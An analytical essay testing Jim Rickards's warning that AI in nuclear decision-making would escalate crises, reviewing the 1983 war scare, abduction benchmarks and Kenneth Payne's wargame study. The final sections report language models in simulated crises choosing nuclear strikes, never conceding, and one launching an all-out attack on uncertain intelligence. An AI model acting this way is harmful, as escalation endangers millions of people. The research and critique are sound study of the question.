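# Jim Rickards's warning about AI in national-security and nuclear decisions

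## What does Jim Rickards warn about, and how does his argument run?

Jim Rickards is an American lawyer, financier and newsletter editor who has argued since January 2024 that artificial intelligence could start a nuclear war. He expects governments to give ordinary software a part in deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons, and he thinks such software would escalate a crisis step by step, without the judgment to stop.

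Rickards spent most of his career in finance. He held senior posts at Citibank and at the hedge funds Long-Term Capital Management and Caxton Associates, and he edits a newsletter called *Strategic Intelligence*. By his own account, he also built predictive models for the CIA. In his April 2024 essay *AI, Gold, & Nuclear War*, he says that from 2004 to 2010 he co-directed Project Prophesy, an agency effort to watch capital markets for early signs of an enemy attack.

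The warning dates from a few months earlier, when Rickards wrote in *Could AI Start Nuclear War?*, an essay for the investment newsletter *Daily Reckoning*, that AI has an internal logic at odds with the human logic that has kept the nuclear peace. He ends the essay by advising investors to own some land, gold and silver, because a nuclear war would make financial assets worthless. His book *MoneyGPT* (Rickards, 2024) came out that November. He spends three chapters on markets and banks and turns to national security in chapter 4, where his main concern is nuclear war. Among his interviews, he gives the argument most fully in Financial Sense's *Jim Rickards on MoneyGPT* (2024), a podcast from the day after publication. He repeats it, with some pushback from the host, in The James Altucher Show's *Jim Rickards* (2024).

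Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and decides whether to order the use of nuclear weapons. Early-warning systems are the satellites, radars and computers that look for incoming missiles and raise an alarm. The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to deciding on and carrying out a strike, though Rickards uses the phrase specifically for the nuclear decision process. Having a human in the loop means that a weapon cannot fire until a person approves.

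Launch on warning is a policy of firing back when sensors detect an attack, before it lands. It leaves only minutes for the decision, so a false alarm can be fatal. Rickards departs from this meaning in his April 2024 essay, where he describes the Soviet version as striking on credible evidence of a *planned* attack, which strategists would call pre-emption. The difference matters because missiles on a radar screen and guesses about an enemy's intentions are very different kinds of evidence to give a computer.

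### The argument in six steps

1. Nuclear wars begin by escalation. Herman Kahn, an American strategist of the 1950s and 1960s, pictured a crisis as a ladder on which each rung is more severe than the last, leading up to nuclear war. Nobody looks out of the window on a nice day and decides to start one, Rickards told Financial Sense. One side provokes, the other answers and raises the stakes. Getting out takes three things, which he credits to Kahn: notice that you are on the ladder, pause, and climb back down.

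2. People have managed this by common sense. Kennedy and Khrushchev did it over Cuba in 1962. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, and an American one, Leonard Perroots, each held back against orders, as Rickards tells it. He identifies what the two officers did with abductive reasoning, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inference to the most plausible explanation of incomplete evidence.

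3. Computers cannot reason this way. Engineers can program deduction (drawing a conclusion from premises) and induction (generalising from many examples). Abduction they have never managed, he says, and he thinks it likely that they never will.

4. An AI in the kill chain would therefore pick up the logic of going up the ladder and lack whatever makes people come down.

5. If both sides have such systems, the tempo rises until the result is a flash war, a conflict that automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can intervene.

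6. So AI must not decide. Rickards would allow it as "a resource or some other adjunct maybe", and he told The James Altucher Show that he has no objection to an AI analyst working off to the side.

Rickards describes Kahn's escalation ladder loosely. He gives it about 45 rungs in one interview and 54 in the other, while Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) has 44. That discrepancy is trivial, but it matters more that Kahn wrote about the ladder partly as a guide to bargaining. A government might climb a rung on purpose, to show resolve and make the other side back down. Sensible people recommended such moves in a good deal of Cold War strategy, so if a machine recommended one, its advice would not necessarily go against common sense.

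Peirce described abduction as reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that, if true, would make the fact unsurprising. This gives only a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true, and a good reasoner drops the suspicion when better evidence arrives. Rickards relies here on Erik Larson, a computer scientist and critic of AI forecasts. One reader's extracts on the Goodreads page for *MoneyGPT* include Rickards's summary of Larson, which compares abduction to the work of a detective who solves a crime that nobody witnessed.

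In the interviews, Rickards stretches "abduction" to mean common sense, and then gut feeling, intuition, sympathy and empathy. These are different abilities. Working out that an alarm is probably false takes inference, but backing down from a real confrontation, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, takes a willingness to accept a loss, which skill at explaining evidence does not provide. A machine might be very good at spotting false alarms and still push too hard in a real crisis.

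The weakest step in Rickards's argument is from "has no common sense" to "will keep escalating". A program without common sense does whatever its rules or training lead it to do, which could just as well be to wait. An early-warning computer that raises no alarm until a second kind of sensor confirms the first would be cautious even though it has no common sense. Rickards also needs to assume that the doctrine engineers write into the system, or the material they train it on, favors escalation. That is plausible, given how much strategic writing deals with threats and retaliation, but only tests on particular systems can settle whether it is true of them.

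When Altucher pressed him on The James Altucher Show, Rickards revealed a problem with his recommendation. Altucher pointed out that software for telling missiles from space junk has existed in some form since about 1990, always with people in the middle, and asked what had changed. Rickards answered that the systems are faster and that governments are now taking the person out, as he said China is already doing. But he also said that even with a person still present, "probably none" of the generals would overrule the AI.

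If Rickards is right about the general, his distinction between advising and deciding is hard to maintain, because an AI that only advises will decide in practice whenever the officer defers to it. James Johnson, whose book *AI and the Bomb* is the subject of Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), avoids this difficulty by treating delegation as a continuum from human judgement to machine autonomy at every stage of the kill chain. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that even with people still in charge, current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up an escalation and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. These dangers arise in the adjunct role that Rickards is prepared to allow.

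### Machines that work as designed

Rickards's main fear is that AI "will function exactly as intended", as he writes in a passage of the book quoted by the Goodreads reader. He predicts that programs meant to save investors from losses will deepen them, and that systems meant to prevent nuclear escalation will cause it. He is more careful in the January 2024 essay, where he allows that AI in command and control might malfunction but thinks it more likely to work as designed and still give deadly advice, because of engineering errors, skewed training data, or correlations too faint for people to see.

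Engineering errors seem out of place on that list, since most people would call the result a malfunction. The charitable reading is that the software correctly follows an instruction its builders did not think through. A trading program designed to sell early in a crash does so and makes the crash worse. A nuclear equivalent might be a system told to preserve the ability to retaliate, which therefore advises firing before the other side's missiles arrive.

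Rickards's worry about training data extends to political bias. In the introduction to *MoneyGPT*, he criticizes a ChatGPT essay on Russia's annexation of Crimea, which in his view repeated Western propaganda by leaving out what he regards as years of Western provocation. Many readers will reject that account of the war, but they can still accept that a system trained on a slanted picture of an adversary will reproduce the slant. In a crisis, this could mislead a leader about the adversary's intentions, which the leader most needs to understand correctly.

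In the 2024 essay, Rickards illustrates his warning with the 1964 film *Fail Safe*. American radar picks up an unidentified aircraft, which turns out to be an airliner off course. Meanwhile a computer wrongly orders a group of bombers to attack Moscow, and Soviet jamming blocks the recall. When the president gets through, the group's commander, Colonel Grady, treats the call as a Soviet trick, as his training requires, and does the same when he hears his wife's voice. One bomber destroys Moscow, and the president has an American plane bomb New York, hoping the sacrifice will prevent further attacks.

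The film doesn't illustrate Rickards's argument well. Its computer malfunctions, which he considers the less likely case, though the Soviet early-warning system also malfunctioned in the 1983 alarm that he retells most often. Grady, the man who could have stopped the attack, follows his instructions so strictly that he is as hard to call off as any machine.

Rickards uses Grady to make a point about deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio that passes for a real person. A modern enemy could forge the president's face and voice, and a modern commander would presumably be trained to distrust them, as Grady was. An officer may then obey a forged order to attack or ignore a real order to stop.

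Forgery also gives outsiders a way to provoke a nuclear war between major powers, known as a catalytic nuclear war. Rickards traces the name to chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being part of it, and notes that a weak state might become relatively strong if the great powers destroyed each other. As early as 1960, Kahn listed catalytic war among the ways a nuclear war might start, and Johnson had linked it to AI a year and a half before *MoneyGPT*. According to Arms Control Today's summary of Johnson, states without nuclear weapons or non-state groups might use AI to set the nuclear powers against each other. Even a perfectly observed ban on AI in the kill chain would not reduce this risk, because no machine has to make a decision for such a war to start.

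### Flash wars and market crashes

Rickards didn't coin "flash war" either. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, used it in Foreign Policy (2018) by analogy with flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and drive prices down before anyone can step in. Johnson opens his book with an imaginary flash war set in June 2025. China and the United States go from peace to using nuclear weapons in under two hours, millions die, and nobody on either side can explain afterwards exactly what happened.

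Rickards reaches the same comparison through finance, his own field. He starts with the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what works for one person will work for everyone. A spectator who stands up at a stadium gets a better view, but once everyone stands, nobody sees any better. Similarly, an investor in a falling market can sell everything, wait in cash and buy back later. This is sound advice for one investor, but if every investor follows it, there are no buyers. Rickards told Financial Sense that people have panicked like this for centuries, and that AI adds speed and uniformity, with large numbers of similar programs all selling at once.

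His historical example is 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20 percent. In the introduction to *MoneyGPT*, Rickards blames portfolio insurance, a product that promised to limit investors' losses. In his account, when prices fell, the insurers bought put options, which pay out if prices fall further. The firms that sold them the options protected themselves by selling stocks short, which pushed prices down again and led the insurers to buy more puts. The usual account has the insurers selling stock-index futures themselves, but there too, selling lowered prices and led to more selling.

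Simple arithmetic, which is not Rickards's own, shows the danger. Suppose each fall of 1 percent sets off sales that push prices down by a further r percent. A first fall of size d grows to d + rd + r²d and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − r) if r is below 1. At r = 0.5, the total fall is twice the first. At 0.9 it is ten times the first, and at 1 or more the sum has no limit, so prices keep falling until something outside the loop stops them. Two states responding to each other's moves are in a similar position, where r is the severity of each response relative to the move before it. In these terms, Rickards claims that AI raises r and shortens the time between rounds.

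Both cases involve reactions to reactions, so the parallel holds to that extent, but they differ greatly in the number of players. A stock market has thousands of traders, and hardly any of them could stop a crash by refusing to sell. A nuclear crisis has two or three governments, any one of which can break the loop by not replying in kind. The stadium problem depends on there being a crowd. Two people who are blocking each other's view can talk, which is roughly what Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

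Market crashes and nuclear crises both also reward going first, but unequally. Before he wrote about AI, Rickards (2023) had already argued that if one side in a nuclear standoff feels cornered, the other may strike first in anticipation. But the first trader out of a crash keeps the money, while a state that fires first at a large nuclear power can expect to be hit anyway, as Rickards concedes when he compares the two sides to scorpions in a bottle. As long as each side's weapons can survive a first strike, a state gains much less from speed than a trader does.

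The comparison with markets favours Rickards on trading halts. After 1987, American exchanges brought in circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices drop too far. They added breakers for individual stocks after the flash crash of 2010, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which urges military leaders to learn from the episode. Rickards thinks such halts are too blunt. He told The James Altucher Show that he would rather slow selling in stages, filling half of each sell order when the market is down 5 percent, a tenth at 10 percent and perhaps nothing at 15. Either method needs an exchange that handles the orders and has the authority to hold them back. Nuclear states have hotlines, but they have no agreed halt and nobody above them to impose one. Scharre made the same point in Foreign Policy, writing that battlefields lack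 the circuit breakers that markets have.

One detail of Rickards's market story counts against his argument. He regrets the loss of the specialist, a dealer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange whose duty was to buy when everyone else was selling, and compares that loss to removing people from the kill chain. But specialists bought because the exchange's rules required it, and gut instinct had little to do with it. A programmer could write a similar rule for a machine.

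Rickards told Miles Franklin Media (2026) that the conclusion of *MoneyGPT* explains why AI will never reach superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human one. He had told Altucher that the reasons were physical constraints such as electricity, training data that fills up with other machines' output, and above all AI's inability to reason abductively. His warning is therefore about giving limited machines too much authority. If computers can reason abductively after all, he loses his main reason for thinking both that they will never surpass people and that they would miss what Petrov noticed. The objection to their speed would still stand.

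## Do the Cold War near-misses show what Rickards says they show?

Nearly all of Rickards's evidence that people know when to stop comes from 1983. In his telling, a Soviet computer model convinced the KGB that the United States was about to attack, and twice that autumn an officer disobeyed orders and prevented a war. The best check on his account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report that the US government kept secret until 2015. For the report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews to find out how frightened the Soviet leaders had really been.

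### VRYAN

Rickards told Financial Sense that VRYAN was a very primitive form of AI that compared the two superpowers on economic growth, population, military strength and many other measures. A wider American lead meant a higher estimated risk of an American attack, and he says the gap had reached the danger level by the early 1980s.

The name, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack, covered both a computer model and a worldwide spying campaign. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. According to the Board, it held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet planners thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force and currency reserves. The model set American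 power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though they would have liked 70. Below 40, they would have considered it dangerously inferior.

By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, well below the 60 that the experts considered safe but still above the critical 40, so Rickards is right that the model's output was alarming. The 1984 date fits his account less well, because he told The James Altucher Show that VRYAN's output was part of the reason the Soviets misread a NATO exercise in November 1983. Blank gives 45 as the 1983 figure in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, but the Board's account is the better authority because it draws directly on the intelligence files.

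Because the scale fixed American power at 100, the Soviet score fell whenever the United States outgrew the Soviet Union, even if nobody in Washington had become more hostile. If the Soviet Union had stood still while the United States grew by 3 percent a year, the Soviet score would have fallen from 60 to 45 in just under ten years. KGB analysts supplied the step from "weaker" to "about to be attacked". They assumed from the start that an America with decisive superiority might strike, and nothing in the model tested that assumption.

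Whether this counts as AI depends on how loosely one uses the term. The Board describes a large database and complex software that kept re-evaluating it, but doesn't indicate that the program learned from examples. People called some hand-built systems AI in those years, so Rickards isn't being absurd. But a language model trained on billions of pages would probably fail in different ways.

It is also unclear how much the model mattered. The Board could not say how far it influenced the Politburo, and found no evidence of any military plan that depended on it. But the Board suspected that a number would appeal to the top leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign-intelligence chief, who warned that the Soviets did not always carry out their plans for computers.

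The spying campaign had worse problems than the arithmetic. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new US administration was actively preparing for war, and he made the search for signs of an attack their top priority. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. The London officers who did this work didn't believe an attack was coming, and two of them complained to their chief. The officers still sent alarming material because Moscow kept asking for it. One report concerned a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on Moscow's list of signs to look for, and headquarters singled it out for praise in March 1984. Another came from a British newspaper and reached Moscow as a top-priority cable.

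The Board saw a self-reinforcing cycle in which frightened leaders demanded reports that frightened them further. Jones and colleagues add that agents' reports also went into the model's database. If so, the computer's output partly reflected the leaders' own fear, which had led them to demand the reports from London.

This is a serious warning, but not quite the one Rickards gives. VRYAN supplied analysis, a role he is content for AI to have, and had no part in firing weapons.

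### Flight 007 and the Oko alarm

In his January 2024 essay, Rickards mentions Korean Air Lines Flight 007 only as one of the events that raised tension, but it deserves more attention. On 1 September 1983, the airliner drifted into Soviet airspace while flying from Anchorage to Seoul. An American reconnaissance plane had been watching Soviet missile tests in the area a few hours earlier, and Soviet air defense officers assumed the airliner was another. They sent up fighters, whose pilots saw the plane in the dark. According to an account of that autumn in the Claremont Review of Books, the pilot who fired later said he could tell the plane was a Boeing, but that he had clear orders and that a civilian plane is easy to convert to military use. The shootdown killed all 269 people on board.

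Trained people made that decision, not a computer, and one of them was close enough to see the target. They used abduction, much as Peirce described it, when they wrongly guessed that a large unidentified aircraft in closed airspace must be a spy plane.

Three and a half weeks later, a person caught a machine's mistake. The Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched for American missile launches, viewing the missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's hot exhaust would stand out against space. On the night of 26 September, computers at Serpukhov-15, the monitoring center outside Moscow, showed one missile coming from the United States, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. The most likely cause is sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

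Rickards writes that the screen flashed "LAUNCH", and that under the protocols this was a computer-generated order to retaliate. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a big red screen showed the word "launch", and that after the later alarms the message changed to "missile strike". In that sequence, the words describe what the Americans appeared to have done, which makes them a warning rather than an order to retaliate.

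The Soviet chain of command also did not allow a computer to give such an order. The Board thought that probably no more than three political leaders could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that the General Secretary might decide alone if time was very short. It found no evidence that even the General Staff could act without them. Crews could not launch their missiles without unlocking codes that only the top leadership could release.

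So his superiors, the General Staff and finally Andropov, by then General Secretary and with his kidneys failing that month, stood between Petrov and a launch. It is hard to say how reassuring this is. The Board estimated that the satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of land-based American missiles, and that the leaders would usually have had ten minutes at most to confer, agree and issue commands. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, believed that they would have retaliated if told of an attack. But ground radar could pick up real missiles about 13 minutes before they landed, and that night it showed nothing. Leaders who waited for the radar would have learned whether the attack was real, but with very little time left to act.

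In his essay, Rickards also describes Petrov as a co-developer of Oko. The Kometa design bureau developed the system, and Petrov was a military engineer who worked with it and knew that it made mistakes. In the interviews, Rickards says only that Petrov had worked on the system, which is more accurate and is enough for his argument.

"Against orders" also needs some qualification. In Rickards's version Petrov called nobody, and the Claremont Review of Books also describes him holding back until radar showed nothing. But Petrov told the BBC that he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He departed from orders by reporting his own judgment instead of passing on the alarm.

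Petrov had good reasons. He was trained in nuclear strategy, expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles or more, and distrusted the equipment. The software counted missiles but could not assess why anyone would fire only five. This case supports Rickards better than any of his others. Even so, a cautious engineer could have written down beforehand most of what Petrov knew: treat a very small attack as suspect, and wait for the radar.

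### Able Archer 83

Rickards tells much the same November story in both interviews. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots of the US Army was responsible for a NATO war game that simulated a nuclear attack. He saw the Soviets arming their bombers and, against orders, called a time-out. The Soviets noticed and stood down.

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 version used new procedures, and in its script, imaginary forces moved from normal readiness up through the alert phases. The Board heard that some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

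*End of Tour Report Addendum*, a memorandum Perroots (1989) circulated on retiring, describes his part in it. He was the Air Force's chief intelligence officer in Europe, based at Ramstein in West Germany. On 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three nights before. One squadron in each regiment had orders to load weapons and be ready within 30 minutes, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every unit. One squadron had asked permission to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. His analysts took this to mean that the crews were loading a real set of weapons that they had never loaded before.

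Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of the real forces. Perroots said the evidence did not justify doing so, but that they should watch carefully, and Minter left the alert level unchanged. Perroots did not run the exercise or stop it, and he did not disobey anyone. The exercise continued to 11 November, by which time the Soviets had evidently ended their alert.

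Rickards may have got the idea from loose summaries. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says Perroots oversaw Able Archer, and the Board itself credits the officers "in charge" of the exercise with doing nothing. Financial Sense's *How AI May Escalate Geopolitical Conflicts* repeats the story of the halted exercise and puts Petrov's alarm after it.

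The correction matters because no machine was recommending that Perroots escalate. If anything, the American warning system gave too little warning. It gave none until about 9 November, when photographs showed fully armed fighters at an East German base. By then the Soviets had kept their aircraft grounded for about a week.

Ignorance helped too. Perroots did not learn until December that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert, with preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. If he had known in November what he found out later, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The Board agrees with Rickards that the officers acted on instinct, but Perroots, with the same instincts and better information, might have recommended an alert.

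### How near was war?

Historians disagree about whether there was a real danger of war. Jones and colleagues think there was, and they rely on the Board's report, which they describe as the only study written with access to all the US intelligence files on the episode. The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, well above the number for earlier exercises, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They took many of these steps in secret. Because propaganda has to be noticed to work, this secrecy is hard to reconcile with the view of US intelligence in 1984 that the war scare was propaganda.

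The historians Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles are the best-known sceptics. Both think that Soviet intelligence officers knew NATO well enough to recognize an exercise, and Miles called his 2020 article on the subject *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a reply to Jones, makes the narrower complaint that writers keep confusing Able Archer with Autumn Forge, the much larger series of field exercises that ended with Able Archer. It adds that none of the incidents Jones cited in his letter had a firm date between 2 and 11 November.

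The complaint about confusion is fair. Blank, for instance, treats an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers as part of Able Archer, whereas Jones and colleagues place it in Autumn Forge. But the Soviet air alert has a firm date. Perroots puts it on the evening of 2 November, and according to the sceptical reply, the Soviet General Staff had set that same day for some forces to go on higher alert. The two sides disagree about what the alert meant.

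Witnesses and later studies don't settle that. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, recalled in an interview reported by the History News Network that his unit and others went on "combat alert", but that he never came close to launching. A CIA study released by the National Security Archive (2025) concluded that its analysts did not know how far the scare reflected real fear of imminent war, and how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used it for their own ends. The Archive also published Perroots's memorandum with the study. The State Department had printed the memorandum in an official history in 2021 but has since deleted it.

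Parts of the Soviet military probably were truly afraid and took precautions, some of them nuclear. Nothing in the record shows that anyone in the Kremlin was about to order an attack. Even the Board, which took the scare more seriously than the intelligence agencies had, found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge" and noted that nobody had detected large-scale preparations for war. Rickards goes further than this evidence when he says that the world narrowly avoided nuclear war.

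### Arguing from near-misses

Rickards told The James Altucher Show that his book has three cases from the 1980s, but he described only those of Perroots and Petrov. He may count VRYAN separately, or he may mean June 1980, when a faulty chip at the North American air defense command produced false reports of a Soviet attack. Either way, another near-miss that ended safely would add less evidence than one might expect.

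Suppose that officers catch each false alarm with probability p, and that missing one starts a war that no historian survives. After five alarms, any surviving historian will find that officers caught all five, whether p is 0.99 or 0.5, even though the chance of catching all five is about 95 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. Survival may itself be some evidence that p is high, though philosophers dispute how much anyone can learn from a fact they could not have failed to observe. The assumption that no historian would survive is also too strong, since a nuclear war might leave many alive. Still, a collection of near-misses excludes the failures that led to disaster, so a success rate calculated from it will be too high.

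Flight 007 suggests what is missing from such a collection. The stakes were low enough for the world to survive the error, so the error is on record. Other people were also escalating that year. Rickards himself describes American bombers flying straight at Soviet airspace and turning away at the last instant. A Soviet marshal ordered the November air alert, and Minter at least asked about responding to it. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA addressed his worry that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". If the outcome depended on which officer held the post, it is weak evidence of how people in general would act.

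The Petrov case supports Rickards's argument. A computer raised a false alarm, and Petrov, drawing on knowledge the computer lacked, made the right call within minutes, without being sure. Perroots is still useful to Rickards as an example of patience, because doing nothing on thin evidence turned out well. But people were responsible for both the escalation and the restraint in 1983, so the year's events don't show a contrast between human restraint and machine escalation. They also don't show whether a machine in Perroots's place would have advised Minter differently.

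## Would an AI system escalate where a person would hold back?

Experiments can test two of Rickards's claims separately: that computers cannot reason abductively, and that in a crisis they would keep climbing the ladder.

### Can machines reason abductively?

Suppose you come home to a wet kitchen floor. A leaking pipe, a spilled glass or rain through the window could explain it. The window is open and the sill is soaked, so you settle on the rain. You haven't proved it, and finding a drip under the sink could still change your mind.

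You thought of some explanations and then picked one. Peirce cared mostly about the first step. The philosopher Gilbert Harman popularized the second in 1965 as "inference to the best explanation", according to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025).

Computer scientists have been programming both for about half a century. Harry Pople published a paper on mechanizing abductive logic in 1973, and he helped build INTERNIST, a program that worked back from a patient's symptoms to the diseases that might explain them. So Rickards is wrong to say that engineers have never managed it. A better complaint, and one closer to Larson's, is that such programs depend on someone listing the possible explanations in advance, so INTERNIST could not diagnose a disease that nobody had entered.

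Language models don't need a list like that, which makes them a fairer test. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 27 sets of problems. When choosing between short explanations of an everyday event, the four larger models were right 88 to 94 percent of the time. Models did worse when they had to come up with an explanation themselves. On diagnosing written medical cases, the best model scored 66 percent and the average was 38 percent.

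The most worrying result for a crisis comes from a task about computer hacking. The researchers gave eight models evidence about an attacker in four to six installments and asked who was responsible after each one. The models rarely changed their first answer. A warning officer also gets evidence in installments, first from satellites and later from radar, and has to be able to drop a theory if radar detects nothing. But the researchers had turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for this task, and none of the eight was among the strongest models of late 2026.

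People have mostly done better than models in comparisons of abductive reasoning so far. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that most earlier studies found models consistently behind humans, and *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey from Salimi's group, concludes that abduction in language models "remains at an early stage". Rickards could fairly cite both, but his argument depends on models lacking this ability entirely, and the papers describe it as uneven.

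The best evidence against him comes from scientific research, where choosing the next experiment means guessing why the last one came out as it did. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models and 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end puts the model ahead.

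I would not infer much from this about a nuclear alert. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, so a bad guess wastes some computer time and the next result corrects it. Petrov could not repeat the night to check his judgment. Also, nobody in TasteVal was trying to fool the researcher, as an enemy in a crisis might.

### Petrov's judgment as a calculation

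Simple arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates Petrov's reasoning in 1983. If the chance of an American attack on any given night were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm were 1 in 1,000, an alarm would be ten times as likely to be false as real, even before considering the number of missiles reported.

The screen shows only five. Suppose that a real attack would look that small 1 time in 100, and a fault would look that small 1 time in 2. Then:

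- Attack with five missiles: 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000
- Fault showing five missiles: 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000

A fault is 500 times as likely.

Now suppose the engineers tell the system that faults happen once in a million nights, and leave out the number of missiles. The same arithmetic gives odds of 100 to 1 that an attack is under way. Adding the missile count lowers the odds to 2 to 1, but they still favor a real attack because the engineers, unlike Petrov, trusted their equipment too much.

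So a machine can do the inference, but whether it gets the right answer depends on its assumptions and on which evidence it considers. I think Rickards still has a good, narrower point, which is that somebody has to realize that the missile count matters, and in a strange enough situation the evidence that matters may be something nobody had thought of.

The decision to fire also depends on how the system's designers weigh the possible losses. Odds of 500 to 1 against an attack leave about a 0.2 percent chance that the incoming missiles are real. A system that minimized expected loss would still recommend firing if its designers had rated losing their country's own missiles on the ground as more than 500 times worse than starting a war by mistake. No reasonable designer would choose that ratio, but one could produce the same result by forgetting to count the harm of a mistaken war.

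### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known test of whether models de-escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

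Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into a menu of 30 options, described in words. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their positions before the crisis. The next eleven apply diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and the last ten are nuclear.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each nuclear level. Tactical use means a nuclear strike on a military target. A strategic threat is an ultimatum aimed at cities, and full strategic war means carrying out that threat.

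| Model | Tactical use or above | Strategic threat or above | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 percent of games, and a strategic threat in 76 percent. The first figure may slightly overstate actual use, because Payne's range includes two options that are only threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for a milder step, in which both sides signaled that they might use nuclear weapons.

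Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower option that a rule simulating accidents raised to full strategic war.

The finding that most supports Rickards's warning is that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. Models did sometimes reduce the violence, but the mildest move they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. In the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders made concessions. Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

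Nuclear pressure didn't often make the opponent back down either, as the other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. This looks like the start of a flash war, but the outcome depended heavily on which model was playing. When Claude played against itself, both sides went nuclear by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

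GPT-5.2 escalated more often when it had a deadline. In open-ended games it reached the tactical level 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline it reached that level every time and won 75 percent. In one of these, it was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike; its stated reason was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne concedes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it very safe.

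One scenario comes fairly close to Petrov's problem. Payne told the models that intelligence showed the enemy preparing a massive first strike, possibly within hours. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, reasoned that acting on a mistake could start the war it was meant to prevent, and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. Claude's restraint contradicts Rickards's theory, though Gemini's attack is consistent with it.

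### How much did the rules matter?

I think the game's rules encouraged escalation quite a lot. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score didn't count civilian deaths. The first-strike briefing also said that failing to act first "means certain destruction". A person playing to win under these rules might well use nuclear weapons too, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

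The accident rule only ever made a choice more escalatory. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games. It also points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or higher in at most 11 percent of its moves, which gives a very different impression from 95 percent of games.

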